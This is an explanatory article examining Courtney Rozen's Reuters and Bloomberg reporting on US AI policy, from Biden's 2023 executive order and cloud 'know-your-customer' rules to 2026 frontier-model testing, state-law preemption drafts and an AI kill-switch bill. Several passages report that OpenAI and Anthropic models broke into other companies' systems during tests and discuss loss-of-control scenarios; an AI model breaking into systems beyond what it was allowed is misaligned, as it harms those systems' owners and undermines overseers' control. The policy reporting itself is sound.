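# Courtney Rozen's reporting on AI regulation and Washington AI policy

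## Who is Courtney Rozen, and what did she report about AI before 2026?

Courtney Rozen is a Washington reporter who has covered US technology policy for Reuters since February 2026. Roush (2026) reported in *Reuters taps Rozen to cover tech policy* that she would start with social media regulation, AI policy and children's online safety, and that she was especially interested in how the technology industry deals with the Trump administration and state governments. Most of her reporting on AI dates from 2026. Before then, she wrote about AI only occasionally, as part of covering the White House for Bloomberg. The most important of those earlier stories were about President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and a January 2024 proposal to make cloud companies report certain foreign customers.

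An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Biden issued one on AI while bills on the subject were languishing in Congress, according to Semafor's *Biden to sign sweeping artificial intelligence order*. Much of the policy debate since then has concerned frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Rozen went on to cover the 2026 agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Commerce announced it two days after he signed his order, according to Lewis Brisbois' *President Biden Signs Executive Order To Guide AI Development* (2023). Preemption, a term that recurs in Rozen's later stories, means a federal law overriding state laws on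 the same subject.

### From transportation to technology

Her first beats had little to do with computers. At Bloomberg Government, a news service on federal policy, she covered the Department of Transportation and transportation policy in Congress, according to her staff page. The oldest story in Insurance Journal's list of her bylines, from November 2019, is about car crashes in states that had legalized recreational marijuana. She then covered the Biden White House. In January 2022, Fortune carried a story she wrote with Josh Wingrove about Biden's plan to order 500 million more rapid Covid tests.

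At Reuters, Rozen first covered federal workers and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Donald Trump created in his second term and Elon Musk initially led. On her Bluesky profile, she describes herself as a tech reporter who still writes about both "sometimes". She has a bachelor's degree and a master's in journalism and public affairs, both from American University.

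### Bylines, sources and successive versions

Reuters and Bloomberg both supply wire stories, which are news agency reports that other outlets republish, often in several successive versions. The same reporting can therefore appear with different opening lines and different names attached. Reuters usually puts its credits at the end. For instance, a short April 2025 story by Shepardson ends with his name after "Reporting by" and his editor's after "Editing by". Outlets that reprint a story may shorten or drop these credits.

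The byline on a Bloomberg story can vary between the sites that carry it. The South African site TechCentral credited a March 2023 story on Biden's national cybersecurity strategy to "Katrina Manson, with Emily Birnbaum and Courtney Rozen", which normally means that Manson was the main writer and the other two contributed. Insurance Journal gave the byline to Manson and Rozen.

Bloomberg Law's *Biden Cyber Plan Would Hold Software Makers Responsible in Hacks* drew on the usual White House sourcing. Officials gave a group of reporters the 35-page strategy in advance, and a senior administration official briefed them on condition of anonymity. The strategy proposed to shift legal responsibility for hacks from the companies that suffer them to the companies that make the software. The official conceded that this needed legislation, might take as long as a decade, and would not happen within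 a year. The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) told its clients that the strategy by itself created no new obligations and had no legal effect. The administration was closer to its goal on minimum security requirements for critical infrastructure. It could impose some of these without Congress, and had already done so for pipelines and railways. According to a note at the end of the article, the editors later added a comment from Google and more from Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser.

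Rozen covered DOGE, but she is not among the seven reporters credited on Reuters' April 2025 story *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*. The story relied on two unnamed people who said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to look for hostile language in staff communications. Reuters wrote that it could not independently confirm this. After publication, the EPA acknowledged looking at AI for efficiency, denied using it with DOGE to make personnel decisions, and did not directly address the surveillance claim. Reuters added this response to the story.

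### Biden's order of October 2023

Bloomberg Law published *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) three days before Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. The article drew on a 111-page draft of the order that Bloomberg Government had obtained. Its public preview has no byline, so the scoop cannot be credited to Rozen.

Insurance Journal credits the story on Biden's AI executive order to Rozen and Akayla Gardner. The first version, whose opening survives in Ponca City News' *Biden signs sweeping executive order regulating artificial intelligence*, described a lengthy order with new standards on security and privacy and far-reaching effects on companies. By the next day, Bloomberg had rewritten the story under the same headline to focus on the signing ceremony, where Biden recalled watching deepfakes of himself and wondering when he had said such things. That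 version, *Biden Signs Sweeping Executive Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is bylined only "Bloomberg News", so it is unclear how much of the wording is Rozen's or Gardner's.

The story reported that leading developers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have to give the government test results on new models before releasing them. The Commerce Department would develop standards for watermarking AI-generated images and audio. The Energy Department would work to ensure that AI systems posed no chemical, biological or nuclear risk, and the Justice Department would set out best practices for investigating civil rights violations involving AI. The order also asked immigration officials to ease visa requirements for foreign talent. The story included approving reactions from IBM and Microsoft but quoted no critics.

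Lawyers who reviewed the order described it as aimed mainly at the government itself. It gave instructions to more than twenty agencies, with deadlines from 30 to 365 days, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. The main duty on companies was for developers of "dual-use foundation models", roughly the large general-purpose models that could also serve dangerous ends, to report to the Commerce Department how they trained and tested them. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in a summary for the legal site Lawfare, likewise described a mandate to share safety tests and other critical information, and noted that it extended to cloud providers. Bloomberg's opening line, that the order "requires developers to safety-test new models", is a little stronger than these descriptions. The government would see the results, but the order set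 up no licensing system, so developers did not need government approval to release a model.

The Bloomberg text was weaker on the source of the government's power. It explained the testing rule as a use of Washington's position as a top customer of the big technology companies, as the story on the draft had. Semafor named the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry in the interest of national defense. Purchasing power works on companies that want to sell to the government, while the Act can bind a developer with no federal contracts. Bloomberg's later version never mentions the Act, so a reader relying on that version could easily have underestimated how widely the reporting duty applied.

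By the administration's own count, announced a week before the 2024 election in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions the order required in its first year. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, as a U.S. government notice of March 2026 confirms. Shepardson reported that in April 2025 Trump's budget office also rescinded a 2024 Biden policy, but still ordered agencies to name chief AI officers and manage the risks of high-impact uses. The testing body continued under its new name. Developers' reporting duty ended with the order, and when Rozen covered government testing again in 2026, she wrote about voluntary agreements with companies.

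The later version of the Bloomberg story also briefly mentions the closed-door sessions on AI that lawmakers were then holding with technology executives. But neither Insurance Journal's list of her bylines nor Fortune's includes a story on the Senate's AI Insight Forums.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Her next AI story came from one instruction in Biden's order. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a company that cannot buy them can rent access to them through a cloud provider. Biden authorized the Commerce Department to write rules on such customers, according to his message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* (2023). Commerce had three months to propose some of the disclosure rules, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

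The draft appeared on Sunday, January 28, 2024, just within the time limit. Early the next morning, Fortune carried Bloomberg's account by Rozen and Hawkins (2024), *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate*, which was based on the public draft. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had already said publicly, at a Hoover Institution event the Friday before, that her department was starting work on requiring American cloud providers to notify it whenever a foreign customer trained a large language model on their servers, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*.

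Rozen and Hawkins reported that the draft would require cloud providers to reveal foreign customers' names and internet addresses and to report suspicious activity. They compared the burden to the "know-your-customer" rules that make banks check who their customers are. They also reported that providers feared American firms would lose business if allied countries imposed nothing similar, and that Commerce might exempt the providers' foreign subsidiaries. Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, which were made outside normal US hours. The public had until April 29 to comment on the draft.

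The proposal had three main parts, which the law firm Blank Rome laid out for clients:

- Providers and their foreign resellers would need a written program for verifying who their foreign customers were.
- Commerce could prohibit or restrict access to US cloud services for particular foreign persons, or for people in particular foreign jurisdictions.
- Providers and resellers would have to report known cases of foreign persons training large AI models whose capabilities might be useful in cyberattacks.

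The story's first sentence is too broad by comparison. It described cloud companies actively investigating foreign clients "developing artificial intelligence applications". A foreign firm that built a shopping assistant on Amazon's servers would have had to prove its identity, like any other foreign customer, but the AI reporting requirement applied to the training of large and potentially dangerous models. Cloud companies would also have had to report only the cases they knew about, which is less than "investigate" suggests. The story was sound on the consequences. It warned that Washington could use the requirements to choke off Chinese firms' access to data centers, and Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* confirmed that Commerce could block or put conditions on certain customers' use of the cloud.

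The story emphasized China, although Raimondo had not named a country that Friday and the identity checks applied to foreign customers in general. Rozen and Hawkins reasonably inferred from context that the effort was "likely to focus on firms from China", and pointed to the chip export controls that Washington had tightened three months earlier.

Bloomberg kept revising the story. In the Fortune copy, Amazon and its peers "would have to devise a budget" for collecting customer details, which is an odd requirement for a security rule. In a later version printed by The Japan Times (2024), they would need to develop a process for it, which fits the written program that Blank Rome described. The budget requirement seems to have been a mistake, and anyone quoting the earlier copy would repeat it.

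Commerce never finished the rule, as far as public trackers show. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not finalized, based on a copy collected in March 2025. FR Tracker, which follows documents in the government's official journal, lists no final rule for the proposal in its entry *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Trump's revocation of the AI order removed only part of the proposal's legal basis. As Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) had pointed out, the proposal also rested on a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity, and the March 2026 government notice still cites that order without mentioning a revocation. Commerce therefore kept a legal basis for at least the identity checks.

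In November 2026 the department again addressed the worry about rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on remote use of advanced American chips ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an export license requirement now covers data centers that use such chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The 2024 draft would have required American cloud firms to identify their customers and pass information to the government. The new rule, which took effect on November 19, controls the chips themselves, including those in data centers abroad.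 The Bureau's announcement does not mention the earlier proposal.

### Federal workers and DOGE

By February 2025 Rozen was writing about the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Insurance Journal lists a February 19 story of hers on plans to lay off at least 40% of the staff at the federal agency that insures mortgages. That November she reported that DOGE had ceased to exist as a centralized body, eight months before its mandate was due to end. Her on-the-record source was Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, which had absorbed many of DOGE's functions. The story mentioned AI only briefly, in describing a project that had outlived DOGE. Officials were still using AI to review government regulations as part of an effort to cut them.

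## What has she reported about government testing of advanced AI models?

Between May and August 2026, Rozen wrote or co-wrote several Reuters stories about whether the government should test frontier models before public release, and which agency should do it. The stories dealt mainly with testing that is voluntary for developers. CAISI was already doing such testing under agreements with individual companies. The White House was planning a separate program that would focus on hacking and give a leading role to a spy agency, the National Security Agency (NSA).

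Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, had made government testing an urgent subject. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos's apparent ability to find security holes in the world's software. Anthropic let only a small group of partners use the model. Rozen's May stories all mention Mythos, and those of May 20 and 21 add that some cybersecurity experts thought the fears about it were exaggerated.

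### The agreements with CAISI

The first story, which Rozen reported with Aditya Soni, was Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, published on May 5. Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release and study their security risks, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2024. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safety guardrails so its staff could test for national security risks. Microsoft said it would develop shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists.

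Most of this came from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a public announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. Rozen and Soni added the alarm over Mythos, which NIST did not mention. The timing makes a connection plausible, but they quoted nobody who said that Mythos had prompted the agreements. They left out that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit instructions from Trump's commerce secretary, and that the secretary had made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. The White House's plans soon put that role in doubt.

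Six days later the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website. On May 11 Rozen reported, under her byline alone, that Reuters had checked the link and found that it led to an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. Commerce and the White House did not immediately respond to her, and she wrote that the reason for the removal was unclear. She did not suggest that the deal had collapsed, and NIST has a copy of the announcement online. Her description of the agreements was a little firmer than NIST's. She wrote that the companies "would hand over" new models before deploying them, while NIST wrote only that the agreements "enable" the government to evaluate models early, which does not commit the companies to submitting every model.

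### The report of May 20

On May 20, Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw (2026) reported in *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* that Trump was likely to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity as soon as the next day. The order would set up a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government about releasing models capable enough to count as "covered." The government would ask developers to provide these models 90 days before public release and to give early access to operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks.

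No official confirmed any of this on the record. A White House spokesperson called talk of policy details "speculation", and the NSA referred questions to the White House. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Trump's principal adviser on cybersecurity, did not respond. Reuters appears to have relied on five unnamed people. Two gave the likely date and described the voluntary framework, but only one of them mentioned the 90 days and the early access for banks. A third, who was familiar with the planning, said the White House was trying to get AI chief executives to a signing ceremony. Two more said the NSA and Cairncross had taken part in discussions across the administration about how to respond to Mythos.

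The third person also named the officials behind the order: White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, her deputy Walker Barrett, science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios, and Cairncross. They had worked on it over the previous month with input from AI companies. An earlier version of the story by Freifeld and Rozen lacks this passage and the one about the ceremony. Both appear in the version that adds Jarrett Renshaw's name, so he may have brought in the extra source, though Reuters does not say so. The credits at the end of the full story list three more reporters, for a total of six, and readers cannot tell which of the sources were Rozen's.

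Only one person described the drafting, but other evidence fits that account. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology publication, that Cairncross's office had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the plan that Tuesday. The order Trump eventually signed, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also gives consulting roles to Wiles, Cairncross and Kratsios by title.

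Other outlets also reported parts of the May 20 story. The Information reported the same day that Trump could sign the order on Thursday, and Axios had published details of it earlier that week. Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw focused more than those reports did on the argument among Trump's supporters.

One group that wanted mandatory tests included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Amy Kremer, a right-wing organizer who had helped arrange a rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The previous Friday, populist supporters had sent the White House a letter asking Trump to require government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems before their release. Kremer told Reuters that calling for new regulation was "antithetical" to her politics, but that the leaders of AI companies could not be trusted to protect the public.

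Reuters reported, without quoting either man, that venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks resisted any requirement. Sacks had stepped down in March as Trump's lead AI official but still co-chaired the president's technology advisory committee. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit often aligned with the industry, argued that holding models back while the government vetted them might bring a short-term advantage over adversaries but would not keep the technology from them for long. He wanted the country to use the models, including to strengthen its defenses.

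Industry advocates told Reuters that they did not object to testing but wanted CAISI to lead it, and that companies would willingly work with its scientists. Brad Carson, a former congressman, called the previous months a "massive wake-up call" about the vulnerabilities AI can create. Reuters noted that Carson helps run a network of super PACs that Anthropic helps fund. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates.

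In their own analysis, Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw suggested that a voluntary review "may represent a middle ground" between the two groups. They also wrote that Mythos and other powerful new models had shifted the balance between the groups.

### A plan that changed

Trump did not sign the order on May 21. Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues (2026), including Rozen, reported that he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", which he did not specify, and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too. A later Reuters version, available as Oman Observer's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites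 need to compete with China*, repeated other outlets' reports that the three men had pushed for the delay and included Musk's reply that "this is false."

The postponement does not show that the May 20 report was wrong. The report described what Trump was expected to do, and he had planned to sign that Thursday afternoon at a ceremony with AI chief executives. The signing was postponed within hours of the event.

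The draft soon leaked, and its terms differed from those Reuters' source had described. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* described a copy that provided for voluntary access of up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quoted the clause, which let developers give the government access for "up to 90 days" before they planned to release a model to "other trusted partners". Reuters' source had mentioned 90 days, but as a fixed period rather than a maximum, and with the wrong end point. The Washington Times (2026) explained that the government's preview came before release to partners, "let alone the general public". The wait before public release could therefore have been longer than 90 days, or shorter if the government used less than its full allowance.

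Trump signed a revised order on June 2, twelve days after calling off the ceremony.

| | Reuters' report, May 20 | Leaked May draft | Order signed June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Counted back from | Public release | Release to trusted partners | Release to trusted partners |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not mentioned | Ruled out | Ruled out |

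Reuters reported a period of 90 days, but the drafters later cut it to 30, the figure in the signed order. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days. The rest of the text changed little. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found only one other notable difference in the section on frontier models, the addition of a formal role for the commerce secretary in the consultations.

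The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access. The order does not mention CAISI, although industry advocates had told Reuters that they wanted it to lead. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the head of NIST.

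The "middle ground" description is only partly accurate. If Axios' account is right, Sacks opposed even a voluntary scheme, and for a few days his side seemed to have won. Then Trump signed nearly the same text. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war". Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing the shorter window as the industry's latest victory. The populists lost outright on the question that had divided Trump's supporters most sharply. They had asked for mandatory government approval, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes it.

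Some critics doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary in practice. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but worried that vague rules for choosing models and partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Lennett reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Senator Bernie Sanders complained instead that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

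### The finalized tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on July 23 that Kratsios was monitoring the OpenAI case, according to a White House official. It also covered the "kill switch" bill and a proposal that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had made before OpenAI's disclosure. Warner's proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the NSA before release. The copy on a congressman's website has no byline, but *Courtney Rozen*, a Journalist.net profile, lists a version run by The Independent among her work, so she probably wrote or co-wrote it.

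Her credit for the next story is firm. Rozen (2026), in *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing*, is the only reporter named. On August 3 she reported that the administration had finalized its voluntary tests of hacking ability and would discuss them with developers the next day. The sourcing is easy to follow:

- A Meta spokesperson confirmed that company's invitation.
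- One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had been invited too.
- The Information was her source for the invitations to OpenAI and Google.
- An unnamed White House official said that the tests were final, but did not immediately explain what they measured, how officials would report the results, or whether the public would see any of them.

The Standard published a fuller version, *Meta Anthropic Google OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*, credited only to Reuters. By then Reuters had two sources for the invitations to Anthropic and OpenAI. The new version also reported that OpenAI had asked the administration to put Commerce's AI safety specialists at the center of any cybersecurity testing. The request matched what industry advocates had told Reuters in May. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its incident.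 The Journalist.net profile lists an Independent story with much the same content, which suggests Rozen kept working on the story.

The companies Rozen had named attended the meeting on August 4. It is less clear whether the tests were final. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also quoted an official who said the framework was complete by the order's August 1 deadline, but Fortune (2026) wrote that the companies had come to review "the current draft". Rozen was right to attribute the claim that they were final to the White House official, since outsiders could not check it.

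They still cannot check it fully, because the administration decided not to publish the framework. Most of what is known comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the arrangement and could submit models for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies were to submit nearly finished models, and a mix of officials rather than a single agency would run the review.

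Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. That would exempt the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Smaller American developers of open models feared that customers would prefer rivals' closed models that the government had reviewed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the framework's secrecy, arguing that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it.

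In her August 3 story, Rozen reported that the government wanted to test AI models' hacking skills. She did not mention that it might get early access to a company's unreleased model for up to a month and help choose which trusted partners could use it next.

The questions she had listed as unanswered remained open for months. At the end of August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce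 key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

By November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

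### The September accord

At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies monitor themselves and hire outside auditors, and their boards review the auditors' reports, whereas in the programs Rozen had covered, government staff examine a model before its release. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

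The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, is not among them.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Reuters covered the meeting, but The Jerusalem Post's copy of the story, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names no reporter, so it can't be credited to Rozen. Stan (2026) says in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Semafor reported the deadlines first.

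By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls meant, among other things, to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

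## What has she reported about bills in Congress and the fight over state AI laws?

While the White House worked on voluntary tests, some members of Congress were drafting binding laws for developers. In June 2026, Rozen reported on a draft House bill that would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. In July, she reported on three proposals for controlling the most powerful models, just after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into another company's.

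These stories are all about Congress. The Journalist.net profile *Courtney Rozen* lists nothing by her about a bill in any state legislature, including California's and Colorado's, but the list is incomplete.

### The preemption dispute

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want Congress to preempt state AI laws. Their first big attempt was a provision of the 2025 budget package, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on those laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the provision, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The administration also failed to get preemption into a second bill in 2025.

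In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. The order could not repeal state laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law that would.

Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow dozens of different sets of rules. Opponents worry that a weak federal law would prevent states from giving workers and consumers stronger protections. Because so few senators were willing to defend a simple ban on state AI laws, supporters had to offer something in return.

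### The line between building and using AI

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, which is text published for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Rozen reported the same day that the draft would bar states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but still let them regulate how people use the technology.

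The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines development as what a developer does to a model before making it available. That includes choosing what to train it for, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their laws on what happens at release or afterward, as well as laws that apply to everyone, such as a general ban on fraud.

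California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, would count as regulating AI development. Your AI Reference (2026) lists it among the laws the draft would override, citing a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call had reported. If a state required employers to tell job applicants when an AI system had ranked them, that law would survive because it regulates how a business uses a finished product.

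Some state laws would be harder to classify under the draft, which protects laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of AI products. AB 2013 is about training, but it requires a public document, which a developer might publish only when it offers the model to customers. Trahan's office had no doubt that the draft would override AB 2013, but California's lawyers could have argued that it was protected as a law on offering AI products.

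The draft went further than Rozen's summary in two ways. She wrote that it would prohibit states from "passing" such laws, but the text would also have barred them from keeping or enforcing existing ones. This mattered immediately because Illinois legislators had just passed a safety bill for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban would also have protected the developer of any AI model, however small. The draft's new federal duties applied only to companies with frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training, so smaller developers would have been exempt from the state rules without facing federal ones.

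### Two versions of the June story

The first version, which Rozen wrote alone, is three paragraphs long and includes no reactions or history. She had a copy of the draft bill and a statement from Obernolte that he wanted comments before introducing it.

Rozen and David Shepardson share the credit for the fuller version, Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star printed. The page's web address contains the words "regulate AI", so an earlier headline probably presented the draft as a bill to regulate the technology. That wording suggests new duties for companies, while the later headline suggests fewer. The draft included both new duties and limits on state rules. The later headline fits the article better, because neither version mentions the new duties, but it is too sweeping. The article explains that states could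 still have made rules on the use of AI.

Rozen and Shepardson added the useful example that states could no longer require testing before a model's release. They also mentioned Trump's broadband threat and the White House's March request but left out the Senate's 99-1 vote. Without the vote, readers had little way of knowing how hard preemption would be to pass.

The longer version also includes reactions from two organizations. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents major technology companies, praised the draft and called for a national standard. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors state regulation, said the draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections". It also listed problems the draft did not address, including discrimination in hiring and housing, AI companions and deepfakes.

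Most of the problems on Public Citizen's list concern how people use AI, so states could have kept acting on them under the draft. The group complained that Congress would still do nothing about those problems. Its stronger objection concerned oversight of AI development, where the draft would have kept states from acting.

Reuters described the draft as "praised by tech firms but criticized by consumer rights advocacy groups", but the split was less clear-cut. Ten days later, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor. The objections also went beyond consumer protection. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt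 state laws.

Rozen and Shepardson also referred to a "bipartisan pair" of lawmakers, although four other House members, two from each party, had joined in releasing the draft. Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft put Trahan at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterm elections.

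### The three-year limit and the audits

Neither version of the Reuters story mentions that the ban on state laws would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, so a reader would reasonably have assumed that the ban was permanent. The three-year limit is in the draft's text. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had it in the headline, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* listed it first among the provisions.

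The story also left out what the states would get in exchange. The draft would have required developers with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defined these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through, for example, a cyberattack or help making a biological weapon. Every six months, the developers would have had to hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI.

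The auditor would have access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would judge whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. The auditor would report to CAISI, and the company would have 30 days after each audit to submit its own report on the findings and how it would respond. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. State attorneys general could request the auditors' reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules, so states would have kept some role in enforcement.

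The draft would have written CAISI into law, given it $100 million a year for three years and put it in charge of the auditors. The center's role was newsworthy because Trump's June order had just passed it over.

States could have lost three years of authority in return for about two years of federal audits. The ban on state laws had no delayed start, but companies would have had a year to publish their plans and hire their first auditors. The audits would have expired on the same day as the ban.

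The first version was a three-paragraph alert, too short to be expected to cover all this. The omission is harder to excuse in the second, which mentioned Nvidia's rise to become the world's largest company. The audits were the main reason a Democrat could put her name to preemption. Without them, the draft looks like another attempt at the moratorium the Senate had rejected.

### The proposals of July

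Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, on the morning of July 23, that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. She credited Politico with reporting it first. Reuters later expanded the story to include two more proposals, and The Star's copy of that version credits the reporting to Rozen alone.

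The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen explained as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. She quoted Lieu calling the bill "urgent, common sense legislation". Neither version of her article includes a comment from OpenAI or any opponent of the bill.

Rozen's account covers only the government's powers under the kill switch bill. The bill would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Officials could start by ordering a slowdown and go as far as a full shutdown. Companies would have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day, according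 to a news article on the website of Lieu's office.

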